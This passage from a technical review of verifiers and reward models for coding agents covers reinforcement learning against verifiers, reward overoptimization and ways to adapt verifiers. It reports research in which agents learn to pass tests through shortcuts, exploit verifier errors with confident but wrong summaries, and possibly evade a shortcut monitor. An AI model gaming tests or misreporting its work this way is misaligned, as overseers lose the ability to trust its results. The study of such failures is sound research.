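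Code survival avoids some of these problems but depends on how closely people check the code. In real sessions studied in *SWE-chat* (2026), 59.4% of agent-written code survived into users' commits. The figure was 65.0% in "vibe coding" sessions, where users leave the coding to the agent. According to the paper, this could mean better code or less scrutiny.

### Evidence from deployed agents

OpenHands says it uses the critic in its software development kit and command-line tool. Its *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that the critic usually scores an attempt in about a second or less. The score can help choose among attempts, decide when to stop, or prompt the agent to refine its work. Users can adjust the threshold for accepting an attempt. OpenHands bases its claims of benefit on the SWE-bench results, not on a comparison of merges or code survival with and without the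 critic.

Other companies also describe real use as different from their training environments, but none of the following accounts includes a test of a benchmark-trained verifier on real outcomes. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, used a model to classify users' replies in 125,528 sessions with an in-house coding assistant. Excluding initial requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, so users rarely say when the agent has succeeded. The team chose not to train a reward model on this feedback because it expected such a model to capture users' varied intentions poorly.

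Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor, a code editor company, trains its coding model on users' responses. They say the user is harder to simulate than the computer. In a live comparison, edits by the updated model persisted 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The comparison shows that companies can measure changes in these signals, but it does not show that a verifier predicts them.

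The closest evidence on a deployed verifier comes from OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a code reviewer trained to search the repository and run code. Pull request authors changed their code after 46% of its comments when Codex had written all the code, and after 53% when a human had. The reviewer also found a larger share of known bugs in human-written code, which suggests that its performance depends on who wrote the code. Trębacz and colleagues treat reviewing code in deployment as a separate task from scoring it during training, because a reward model used in training can tolerate more false alarms and use extra information about the task.

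## What happens when the agent is trained against the verifier?

In the cases so far, developers changed the agent by replacing its model, scaffold or tasks. In reinforcement learning, the verifier's own scores change the agent. The agent makes several attempts at each task, the verifier scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the verifier overrates some kind of failure, the agent learns to produce more of it. The verifier then makes more mistakes, even though it is the same verifier as before.

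### One update on two trajectories

For a simple kind of reinforcement learning called policy gradient, Shum and colleagues write the update as

∇J(θ) ≈ E[r(τ) × ∇ log π(τ)]

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, π(τ) is the probability that the policy produces trajectory τ, and r(τ) is the verifier's score. The term ∇ log π(τ) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make τ more likely, and E is the average over the policy's own attempts. The ideal update replaces r(τ) with the true outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

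Suppose a policy makes only two kinds of attempt at the Django username issue, each half the time. One fixes both validators. The other fixes only the ASCII validator but ends with a confident summary, and the verifier gives it a higher score. Let θ be a single number, the log-odds of the correct attempt:

| | Correct attempt | Wrong attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
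| ∇ log π | +0.5 | −0.5 | |
| Verifier's score | 0.6 | 0.8 | |
| Contribution using the verifier's score | +0.15 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Contribution using the true outcome | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |

Training on the verifier's scores lowers θ and makes the correct attempt less likely, whereas training on the true outcomes would have made it more likely. If p is the probability of the correct attempt, the expected gradient is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two attempts' scores. Its sign depends only on which attempt scores higher, so further updates keep making the correct attempt less likely.

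Shum and colleagues trained their agents with GSPO, which takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average for the group of attempts at the same task, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The two attempts above would get −1 and +1, just as they would if their scores were 0.70 and 0.71. A tiny reversal can therefore do as much harm as a large one. Adding the same amount to every score for a task has no effect.

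With this method, ranking within each task should matter more than calibration. A perfectly calibrated verifier doesn't always give the same expected update as the true outcomes, although Shum and colleagues argue that it does. If the verifier gives every attempt its task's success rate, as in the earlier example, it is perfectly calibrated, but the expected update is zero because all attempts at a task have the same score.

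Training also uses more of the scores than Best@K does, because GSPO learns from every attempt in the group (16 per task in these experiments).

### How a rare error takes over

Take the earlier example in which half of all attempts are correct and 5% of the wrong ones outscore every correct one. Suppose developers collect eight attempts per task, keep the one with the highest score, and train the policy until it produces the same mix of attempts as the ones they kept. They then repeat the process with the same verifier:

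| | Correct | Wrong, low score | Wrong, very high score | Within-task AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 0.95 |
| After round 1 | 81.4% | 0.3% | 18.3% | 0.01 |
| After round 2 | 19.8% | almost 0% | 80.2% | almost 0 |
| After round 3 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% | almost 0 |

The first round of training against the verifier greatly improves the agent, but it also removes nearly all the failures that the verifier can recognize. Most of the remaining failures score higher than every correct attempt, so the second round selects mostly failures. The verifier's average score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

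Real training changes the policy much less in each round, and a verifier's errors vary between tasks, so the decline would be slower and perhaps only partial. Still, the example shows why a high AUC on the original policy's attempts doesn't guarantee a good reward later in training.

### Similar selection, different training

Shum and colleagues used the two early verifiers with similar Best@K gains as rewards. Training improved steadily with one, which they call verifier A, but became unstable with verifier B and eventually collapsed:

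| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Best@K gain, in points | +4.7 | +4.5 |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| ECE | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Training trajectories | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Successes to failures in training | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Policies in training | mixed | Claude Sonnet 4 only |
| Task sources in training | mixed | SWE-rebench only |

Verifiers that give similar gains from selection evidently don't always give usable rewards. But the experiment can't show which difference between the verifiers caused the collapse. Verifier B's training data was entirely off-policy (it came from a model other than the policies tested), but it also had a different class ratio and a single task source.

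Shum and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the class ratio explains much of the calibration gap. Changing only the ratio from 2:1 to 1:4 raised ECE on Qwen3-Coder-Max from 0.121 to 0.299 but lowered AUC by just 0.013. Replacing mixed policies with Claude alone lowered AUC by 0.023. These two drops add up to less than half of the 0.095 AUC gap between verifiers A and B, and using SWE-rebench alone raised AUC slightly, so some of the AUC gap remains unexplained.

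Verifier B ranked attempts worse from the start, which may explain the collapse without any distribution shift. Shum and colleagues measured the verifier's calibration on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max but trained a different model, a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B. They don't report how well either verifier ranked that model's attempts early and late in training. If AUC started high and then fell, optimisation is the likely cause. They also show only one training run per verifier, so chance may have played a part.

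### Combining the verifier with tests

In their main experiment, Shum and colleagues added SWE-RM's score, s, to a reward based on tests:

- 1 + s if the attempt resolved the issue
- s if the attempt finished but didn't resolve the issue
- −0.5 + s if the attempt didn't finish

Since s is between 0 and 1, a failed attempt can never get a higher reward than a successful one. The verifier can only change how successes rank against each other and how failures rank against each other, where tests alone often can't distinguish them. For example, if all 16 attempts at a task fail, a plain pass-or-fail reward gives each the same value and the policy learns nothing from them.

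Tests provide this protection only on tasks where some attempts pass. When all the attempts in a group finish and fail, the verifier's scores are the only source of differences between them. GSPO scales those differences up however small they are, so the verifier's scores determine the whole update for that task.

The agent trained with both tests and SWE-RM's scores solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified in single attempts, compared with 51.8% for the agent trained with tests only. With SWE-RM's scores alone, the agent improved faster at first than with tests but did worse later. Shum and colleagues think inaccurate scores caused this. The agent may have learned to exploit the verifier's errors, but the errors could also have held it back even if their rate stayed the same throughout training.

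They tested the same agents on four other benchmarks:

| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM and tests | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

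There is moderate evidence that the combined reward is better than tests alone. The agent trained with it solves 15 more tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a lead of 1.5 standard errors if the two agents' results differ on 100 tasks. It solves seven more on SWE-bench Multilingual and apparently two more on Terminal-Bench, where the percentages fit a total of 80 tasks. The combined reward comes first on all five benchmarks, but one lucky training run could raise all five scores, so this is weaker evidence than five separate experiments would provide.

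The harm is much clearer with the poorly calibrated verifier, whose agent scored 37% to 50% lower than the agent trained with tests. This was a third verifier, separate from verifier B. It was trained on only 5,000 trajectories, all by Claude on SWE-rebench tasks, with one success for every two failures. It also had a lower AUC than SWE-RM, so poor ranking may have done more damage than poor calibration.

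On these four benchmarks, SWE-RM's scores alone were about as good a reward as tests, and in a separate experiment Dockerless's scores were nearly as good. So a trained verifier can remain a useful reward under at least limited optimisation. Shum and colleagues' runs lasted about 100 training steps, and a longer run would give the policy more chances to exploit the verifier's errors.

### How the true reward rises and then falls

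The classic measurements of this problem come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied language models answering ordinary prompts, not agents. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimised policies for the proxies' scores.

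They measured how far each policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, which is zero if the two give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward R fitted these curves:

best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy's reward is defined as zero, and α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Both curves rise and then fall, even as the proxy's score keeps improving. For selection, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

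Picking the best of n answers limits how far a policy can move, because its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 2.5 for 32 candidates and 10 for 60,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, although it needs more divergence than selection to get the same improvement. A verifier that does well with 32 candidates may therefore never have been tested under optimisation as strong as that in a long training run.

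Gao and colleagues think the fall in gold reward comes mainly from distribution shift. If the proxy's score were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation would partly select for high noise, but the gold reward would still rise. For the gold reward to fall, the proxy must be wrong in some other way. For example, it may have learned to reward longer answers and continue to do so after longer answers have stopped being better. This explanation fits the curves, but they didn't test it separately.

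Larger proxies and more training data both delayed the fall in gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point worked only like stopping early, since it didn't raise the gold reward at a given distance from that point. This result may depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one. With policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. This is some evidence that more capable policies don't always break a verifier sooner. But Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, and they note that neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

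They also used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh data. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gold reward is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

At the distance where the reward peaks with a single reward model, R equals βd. Using two reward models adds βd × log 2, an increase of 69%. This figure is a prediction, not an experimental result, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the total distance is the sum of the distances covered in each round. Under these assumptions, the formula also implies that more rounds always help, which can't be right. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula fails at very short distances, and many short rounds would each cover only a very short distance.

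*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the amount of preference data and the distance the policy moves from its starting point as separate budgets, because a reward model trained on little data may be reliable only near the starting policy.

### Coding rewards as the policy improves

*The Verification Horizon* reports a similar gap between measured and real success in coding agents, though the reward came from tests, not a trained verifier. The Qwen Team trained versions of its Qwen-Turbo model with reinforcement learning. In a run without safeguards, the share of attempts that passed the tests could stay high or rise while more of them relied on shortcuts, passing without solving the task as intended. Late in training, the share of passes without a detected shortcut dropped sharply.

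In another run, a monitor read the full trajectory and lowered the reward for attempts that used a known shortcut. The table compares the resulting agents. The total pass rates are sums of the published rates with and without a shortcut:

| Benchmark | Monitor in training | All passes | Passes without a detected shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | no | 77.8% | 36.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | yes | 65.7% | 65.0% |
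| SWE-bench Multilingual | no | 74.5% | 50.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | yes | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | no | 54.0% | 33.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | yes | 50.4% | 50.3% |

A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the unmonitored agent on every benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, more than half of that agent's passes involved a detected shortcut.

These results probably make the monitor look more effective than it is, because the same kind of monitor shaped the reward and measured the outcome. The agent may have learned to avoid the patterns the monitor detects while using others it misses. Conversely, some flagged attempts may have contained a correct fix that the agent could have found without the shortcut. An independent check, such as human review of a sample from both agents, would show how much of the 20-point average improvement is real.

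The team also analysed Qwen-Turbo's attempts on training tasks, after removing several known shortcuts from the environments. Most of the suspicious behaviours it looked for were associated with below-average pass rates, but attempts with one of them, 4.3% of the total, passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. By the policy-gradient formula, reinforcement learning would tend to make that behaviour more common, unless the pass rate was higher only because the tasks were easier.

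The choice of evidence can also make a reward harder to exploit. One study of web page generation compared static judges, which read the code or looked at screenshots, with an interactive judge, which operated the page in a browser. Policies trained with the static judges learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. Trajectory verifiers that rely on an agent's account of its work may be exploitable in a similar way, because an agent can change its account more easily than it can fix a bug.

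Another of the team's experiments supports Shum and colleagues' finding that different uses need different verifiers. Four models graded complete software projects that agents had written from a specification. Claude Opus 4.7 picked the best of up to four projects 70.4% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 54.5%. But the two were almost equally good as filters. The projects that Claude scored at least 8 had an average test score of 0.615, and those that DeepSeek scored at least 8 averaged 0.611. A grader good enough to filter training data may therefore be a poor source of rewards, which depend on how it ranks all the attempts.

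*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward can remain effective as policies improve. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise holds that a sufficiently capable policy will eventually break a fixed verifier. Both claims are plausible but go beyond the measurements. The Qwen-Turbo runs show only that one reward failed during training, and they don't separate the effect of a more capable policy from that of longer optimisation.

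### Updating the verifier during training

During reinforcement learning, the policy changes with every update and can move away from the verifier's training data. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on predicting the final reward of unfinished coding attempts, reports that learned critics can be sensitive to changes in policy and scaffold. An obvious remedy is to keep collecting new data as the policy changes.

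Researchers have tried several ways of training a policy and its reward model together, mostly outside agent tasks:

- *Cooper* (2025) updates a reward model that judges responses with the help of a reference answer. It reports better results than training with either a rule-based or a model-based reward alone, and says that updating counters the exploitation seen with a static reward model.
- *SPARK* (2025) trains one model to answer questions and to judge answers. It reuses the policy's own checked answers as training data for judging, so that data keeps pace with the policy.
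- *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) alternates one policy update with a few updates of a critic. Before each critic update, the new policy produces fresh outputs and a task verifier checks them. Only the critic's final layers change, which keeps the updates cheap.

*Cooper* provides the most direct evidence for updating a reward model, but it also combines rule-based and model-based rewards, so its advantage over either one alone can't be attributed to updating alone. Its tasks also have reference answers, which make reliable new labels much easier to get than for most agent tasks. A coding verifier needs tests or human review for at least some of the new attempts. Training it on its own verdicts instead could reinforce the errors that the policy was exploiting.

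The monitor in *The Verification Horizon* is closer to a verifier that is updated as the agent trains. After each stage of training, the team sampled attempts from the current policy, favouring those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list before the next stage. But the team compared this monitor with having no monitor, so the results don't show whether the updates helped. The team lists periodically updating a model-based evaluator as future work. Shum and colleagues didn't compare a frozen SWE-RM with an updated one either.

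A fair comparison would start two runs from the same policy and verifier, then freeze the verifier in one and update it in the other. The frozen verifier would first need extra training on as many newly labelled attempts as the updated one will receive, all from the starting policy. Otherwise, the updated verifier might do better only because it had more data. At several points in each run, the experimenter would measure within-task AUC on the current policy's attempts, using tests or reviews that were not used in the reward. If updating helps by adapting the verifier to the changing policy, AUC should fall in the frozen run and hold steady in the other.

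## Which training data and retraining strategies restore ranking on new agents?

If a verifier ranks a new agent's attempts badly, it can be trained on attempts by that agent. Two groups have tested this for coding agents. An early, small experiment found a large benefit from including the agent's own attempts in the training data, but a later experiment with stronger models found almost none.

### The early result

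Pan and colleagues trained the SWE-Gym verifier to pick among attempts by their own agent, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Their off-policy set of labelled trajectories contained 443 successful attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their on-policy set contained 875 by the agent itself. They added an equal number of failures to each set, for a total of 2,636 trajectories.

They then trained versions of the verifier on different parts of this data. With eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, the verifier trained on both on-policy and off-policy data reached a Best@8 of about 27%. On-policy data alone gave moderate gains, while with off-policy data alone, Best@K levelled off early at about 22%. The verifier closed about 0.38 of the gap between the agent's pass@1 (20.6%) and its oracle pass@8 (37.8%) when trained on both, and about 0.08 when trained on off-policy data alone.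 These shares are approximate because the 20.6% comes from attempts generated without randomness, while most of the candidates were generated with some.

The comparison changes the amount of data as well as its origin. Pan and colleagues don't give the size of each training set in this experiment, but if they used all their data, the mixture was three times as large as the off-policy set. Switching the training method to LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small number of added weights, raised Best@8 with mixed data from 27.2% to 29.8%. This gain is half as large as the gap between the off-policy and mixed-data results.

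The off-policy set may also have allowed the shortcut described earlier, in which a verifier treats one policy's style as a sign of success. Claude produced 67 of the 491 successes that the group originally collected from the two models, but at most 163 of the 5,557 failures. If the group drew its failures at random, about 80% of Claude's trajectories in the off-policy set were successes, compared with 47% of GPT-4o's. A verifier could lower its training error by recognizing Claude's style, but that wouldn't help it rank attempts by a Qwen model.

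### The same comparison with stronger policies

Shum and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own training method. They trained their on-policy verifiers on attempts by the policy under test, either Qwen3-Coder-Flash or Qwen3-Coder-Max, and their off-policy verifier on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.

| Training data | Best@32, Flash | Best@32, Max | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max | ECE, Flash | ECE, Max |
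|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 58.6% | 71.0% | 0.785 | 0.727 | 0.148 | 0.067 |
| Off-policy | 58.2% | 70.6% | 0.778 | 0.728 | 0.113 | 0.145 |
| Mixed | 59.6% | 70.2% | 0.804 | 0.751 | 0.033 | 0.082 |

Off-policy training lowered the verifier's gain over a single attempt by 0.4 points on each policy, or two tasks out of 500. The gain was 7.0 points with on-policy training and 6.6 with off-policy training on Flash, and 4.0 and 3.6 on Max. If the two verifiers' results differ on 50 tasks for each policy, the average loss has a standard error of about 1 point. The true loss could then be 2 points, but probably not as large as the 5-point gap between off-policy and mixed data in the SWE-Gym experiment.

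Mixing had no consistent effect on selection, since the mixed verifier came first on Flash and last on Max. It had the highest pooled AUC on both policies, which is one reason Shum and colleagues recommend it, but pooled AUC is weak evidence about selection. The mixed verifier was the best calibrated of the three on Flash, but on Max the on-policy verifier had the lowest ECE.

Several differences could explain why off-policy data did so much worse in the SWE-Gym experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 is probably closer in ability to the Qwen3-Coder models than GPT-4o was to a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 agent that solved a fifth of its tasks. All of the later off-policy data came from one model, so the verifier couldn't use differences between policies as a shortcut. The later verifiers also had a newer base model and a much longer context window.

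Off-policy data can hurt performance more in other fields, such as robotics. *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (2026) used small verifiers to steer robot-control policies and swapped the verifiers of two policies that did the same tasks. It concluded that data from another policy was unsuitable for improving performance this way. The verifiers take about 20 minutes to train, so training a new one for each policy is reasonable in that setting.

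Neither coding experiment tests whether training on several scaffolds helps with a new one. To train SWE-RM itself, Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 attempts in OpenHands and SWE-agent, and about 100,000 were usable. They don't report how many came from each scaffold, and they tested the verifier only in OpenHands. Comparing SWE-RM with a version trained without the SWE-agent data, on attempts in SWE-agent, would show what that data contributed.

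### How much data, and in what proportions

The amount of training data had a clearer effect than its origin. Shum and colleagues trained verifiers on samples of different sizes, each drawn evenly from their policies and task sources. With fewer than 5,000 trajectories, Best@K could fall as K grew. With more than 20,000, it generally rose, and gains from more data leveled off at about 25,000. Calibration kept improving beyond that point, with ECE falling from 0.481 with 500 trajectories to about a seventh of that with 100,000.

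A team that only wants to select among candidates may therefore need about a quarter of SWE-RM's data, or 25,000 attempts. Pan and colleagues report that an attempt by a frontier model usually cost a dollar or more when they ran their experiments, so collecting that many would have cost at least $25,000. Many attempts are also unusable, and each one needs a label from tests or a reviewer.

The next experiment kept the amount of data fixed and changed the ratio of successes to failures:

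| Successes to failures | Flash: ECE | Flash: Best@32 | Max: ECE | Max: Best@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 62.0% | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 60.8% | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 61.0% | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 61.6% | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 60.2% | 0.541 | 70.6% |

Shum and colleagues chose a 2:1 ratio, which has the best AUC and calibration on both policies. The ratio hardly affects selection. The best and worst ratios differ by nine tasks on Flash and twelve on Max, and 1:4 comes second on Flash and first on Max.

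The calibration errors mostly follow from the success rate in the training data. A verifier trained at 1:8 gets one success for every eight failures, but Max succeeds on 67% of attempts, or about two successes for every failure. By the odds formula given earlier, the verifier's odds should be about 16 times higher on Max, which turns a score of 0.20 into 0.80. The success rate doesn't explain everything, because ECE is worse at 1:2 than at 1:4 on both policies. Chance differences between training runs may account for this.

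### Five ways to adapt a verifier

A team whose verifier worked well on its old agent has five main options for using that verifier on a new agent. The label counts in the table are rough estimates.

| Option | What it can repair | What it needs | Evidence on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate the scores | scores that are too high or too low overall | about 100 labelled attempts | better calibration, same choices |
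| Fine-tune on a small sample | an unfamiliar format or style, and some shortcuts | hundreds of labelled attempts or more | indirect |
| Retrain on a larger mixture | the same problems, and short context windows | up to about 25,000 labelled attempts | the two experiments above |
| Combine several verifiers | errors that the verifiers don't share | several verifiers and a small labelled sample | repeated judgements by one model |
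| Add tests | misleading text and attempts too long to read | code that runs, but no labelled attempts | gains that shrink on stronger policies |

#### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration replaces each score with a corrected one. If z = log(s / (1 − s)) is the log-odds of a score s, two common methods are

temperature scaling: z′ = z / T

Platt scaling: z′ = az + b

Developers fit T, or a and b, on attempts with known outcomes. Both methods keep the order of the scores when T and a are positive, so the verifier picks the same candidate as before.

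Temperature scaling moves scores toward or away from 0.5, but a score of exactly 0.5 stays there for every T because its log-odds are zero. It therefore can't correct the earlier example, where the success rate rises from 50% to 75% and a score of 0.5 should become 0.75. Platt scaling can, with a = 1 and b = log 3.

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can correct more complicated errors than Platt scaling. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), it also needs more labelled data to avoid overfitting. It can give several candidates the same score. Histogram binning, which *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses as a baseline on reasoning tasks, replaces each score with the success rate of the score interval it falls in. This can reverse the order of two candidates if a higher interval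 happens to have a lower success rate in a small sample.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives an example from agents that write machine-learning programs. One of its selectors, Kev-9B, chose the better of two options only 54.5% of the time but had an average confidence of 0.89. Temperature scaling repaired its calibration, which would have let a user see how little to trust it, but left its accuracy unchanged.

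Teams have to refit the calibration correction for each new agent. In *BALAR* (2026), a study of agents that ask questions before answering, every fitted temperature was above 1 on one dataset and below 1 on another. The models were overconfident on the first dataset and underconfident on the second, so using either dataset's temperature on the other would have worsened calibration. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, reinforcement learning also changes the score distribution as the policy improves, which makes an earlier correction out of date.

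#### Fine-tuning on a small sample

Continuing to train the old verifier on a few hundred of the new agent's attempts could teach it the new tool format, or teach it that this agent ends attempts with confident summaries even when it fails. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Shum and colleagues report testing this. The verifiers that did poorly with 500 to 5,000 trajectories had no earlier verifier training, so their results may underestimate how well a verifier already trained on 100,000 trajectories would do.

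The main risk is that the verifier learns accidental features of a small sample. LoRA may reduce this risk by limiting how far the model can move from its starting point, which Pan and colleagues suggest is why it beat full fine-tuning. This limit should matter even more with less data.

The choice of attempts also matters. If most successes come from easy tasks and most failures from hard ones, the verifier can learn to recognize easy tasks, which doesn't help it choose among attempts at the same task. Including both successes and failures at each task avoids this. When Pan and colleagues trained verifiers for a second scaffold, MoatlessTools, they kept at most two successful attempts per task so that easy tasks wouldn't dominate.

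#### Retraining on a larger mixture

Those MoatlessTools verifiers were also trained from scratch for a new scaffold, using only attempts by the agents they would later judge. With eight attempts at each of 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks, a 32-billion-parameter verifier raised the success rate from 19.7% to 26.3%, and a 7-billion-parameter verifier, paired with a weaker agent, raised it from 10.0% to 13.3%. The smaller verifier's results stopped improving after four attempts, even when it judged the stronger agent, so new data from the right agent evidently doesn't make up for a verifier that is too small.

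If the verifier still has to judge the old agent, adding the new agent's attempts to the old training data is safer than replacing that data. There is weaker evidence that a mixture also prepares a verifier for agents it wasn't trained on. The off-policy results with Claude are encouraging, and Gandhi and colleagues' critic, trained on attempts by two policies, helped several agents, although it gave advice instead of ranking. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that labels for behaviours such as skipped tests may help too.

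A new training mixture should have a similar ratio of successes to failures for each policy and scaffold, so that the verifier doesn't learn to score one agent's style higher. If the new agent's attempts are too long for the verifier's context window, the team should also lengthen it during retraining. If reinforcement learning keeps changing the agent, the team may have to repeat these steps while the agent trains.

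#### Combining several verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues developed Weaver, which turns each verifier's score into a yes-or-no vote and gives more weight to accurate verifiers. It estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree, mostly without labels.

A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose half of all attempts are correct and three verifiers make independent errors, each equally often on correct and wrong attempts. If two of them have accuracies a and b, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), so

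2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

If A and B agree on 62% of attempts, A and C on 56%, and B and C on 54%, the left-hand side is 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. Multiplying the first two values and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.36 for verifier A, so its accuracy is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 for B and 0.6 for C. Accuracies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would also satisfy the equations, so the method requires most verifiers to be better than chance.

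Weaver fits a more general version of these equations to all pairs of verifiers, with separate error rates for correct and wrong answers. In the main experiment, it combined up to 33 reward models and prompted judges to choose among 100 answers by Llama 3.3 70B. Averaged over four benchmarks, the success rate rose from 68.4% for a single answer to 87.7%, against an oracle pass@100 of 91.9%. Weaver recovered 0.82 of the headroom, while an unweighted average of ten leading reward models recovered 0.03. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, dropping uninformative verifiers that gave nearly every answer the same vote raised the success rate from 52.0% to 72.7%.

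These benchmarks consist of maths and knowledge questions and don't involve agents. The results are hard to carry over to coding attempts, partly because coding attempts take more work to label. Weaver needs labels for only a few questions, and one reference answer is enough to mark all 100 answers to a question. With coding agents, someone has to test or review every attempt separately.

Shared errors are the larger problem. In the example, suppose B and C both reward confident summaries and therefore agree on 70% of attempts instead of 54%, while their accuracies and their agreement with A stay the same. The method would then estimate B's accuracy as 0.95 instead of 0.70 and A's as 0.63 instead of 0.80, so A, the best verifier, would get the least weight. The scores of Weaver's verifiers had an average pairwise correlation of only about 0.03. Trained coding verifiers probably share more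 errors, since many of them learned from OpenHands trajectories.

The closest evidence on agent trajectories comes from combining several judgements by one model. Kwok and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked a successful attempt above a failed one in 74.7% of pairs with one judgement per pair, and in 77.4% with the average of 16. Using any one of their three questions gave between 75.2% and 76.4%, and combining all three gave 78.3%. Averaging removes random variation but not errors the model makes every time, which may be why the gains are small.

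#### Adding tests

Tests provide the most independent second check because their results come from running the code rather than from the agent's account of it, so a new scaffold, a new writing style or a very long log can't distort them. They need no labelled attempts, but somebody has to get the repository running, and a model usually has to write the tests.

Model-written tests can also miss bugs. For the Django username bug, a test that checks only the ASCII validator would pass the patch that leaves the Unicode validator unfixed. Tests also become less useful as agents improve, as Shum and colleagues found with DeepSWE's tests.

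Tests and trained verifiers can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A verifier gives nearly every attempt a different score, so it can separate patches that pass the same number of tests. Shum and colleagues note that combining the two improved selection in both R2E-Gym and DeepSWE. A natural way to combine them is to discard the patches that fail the most tests and use the verifier to choose among the rest. The tests then limit the damage if the verifier does badly on a new agent.

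### Checking a verifier on a new agent

Before choosing among these options, a team should measure whether it has a problem. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the procedure.

A team replaces its coding agent. On the old agent, its verifier recovered half the headroom. The team takes 100 issues with reliable tests, from repositories outside the verifier's training data, and has the new agent attempt each one eight times. It runs the tests on all 800 attempts, then lets the verifier pick one attempt per issue:

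| Result of the eight attempts | Issues | Solved by a random pick, on average | Solved by the verifier's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Some succeed | 50 | 25 | 28 |
| None succeed | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 58 |

Pass@1 is 55%, Best@8 is 58% and oracle pass@8 is 80%, so the verifier has recovered 3 of the 25 points of headroom between pass@1 and the oracle, or 0.12. Ranking can only make a difference on the 50 issues that have both passing and failing trajectories. The verifier picked a passing trajectory on 28 of them, with a 95% interval of roughly 21 to 35. Random picks would average 25, so the verifier may be no better than chance. Recovering half the headroom would take 37 or 38 passing picks, which is outside the interval, so the ranking has almost certainly become worse.

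Detecting a smaller loss would take a larger sample. To distinguish a verifier that recovers 0.3 of the headroom from one that recovers 0.5, the team would need about 90 issues with mixed results, or 180 issues in total. If there are no tests and people have to review the patches, they can judge only the verifier's pick and one random attempt for each issue. That takes 200 reviews instead of 800, but gives a noisier comparison and no oracle score.

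Next, the team reads the failures that the verifier ranked first. There are 42, but for 20 of them no correct attempt was available. In the other 22 cases, the team compares the chosen failure with a correct attempt at the same issue, because a feature that appears in both can't explain the wrong choice. It finds four kinds of case:

- In 12 cases, the failed attempt ends with a confident summary and the correct one doesn't.
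- In 4 cases, the correct attempts were too long for the verifier to score.
- In 3 cases, the chosen patch misses a single condition and is hard to tell from a correct one.
- In 3 cases, the chosen patch looks right and the test seems to be wrong.

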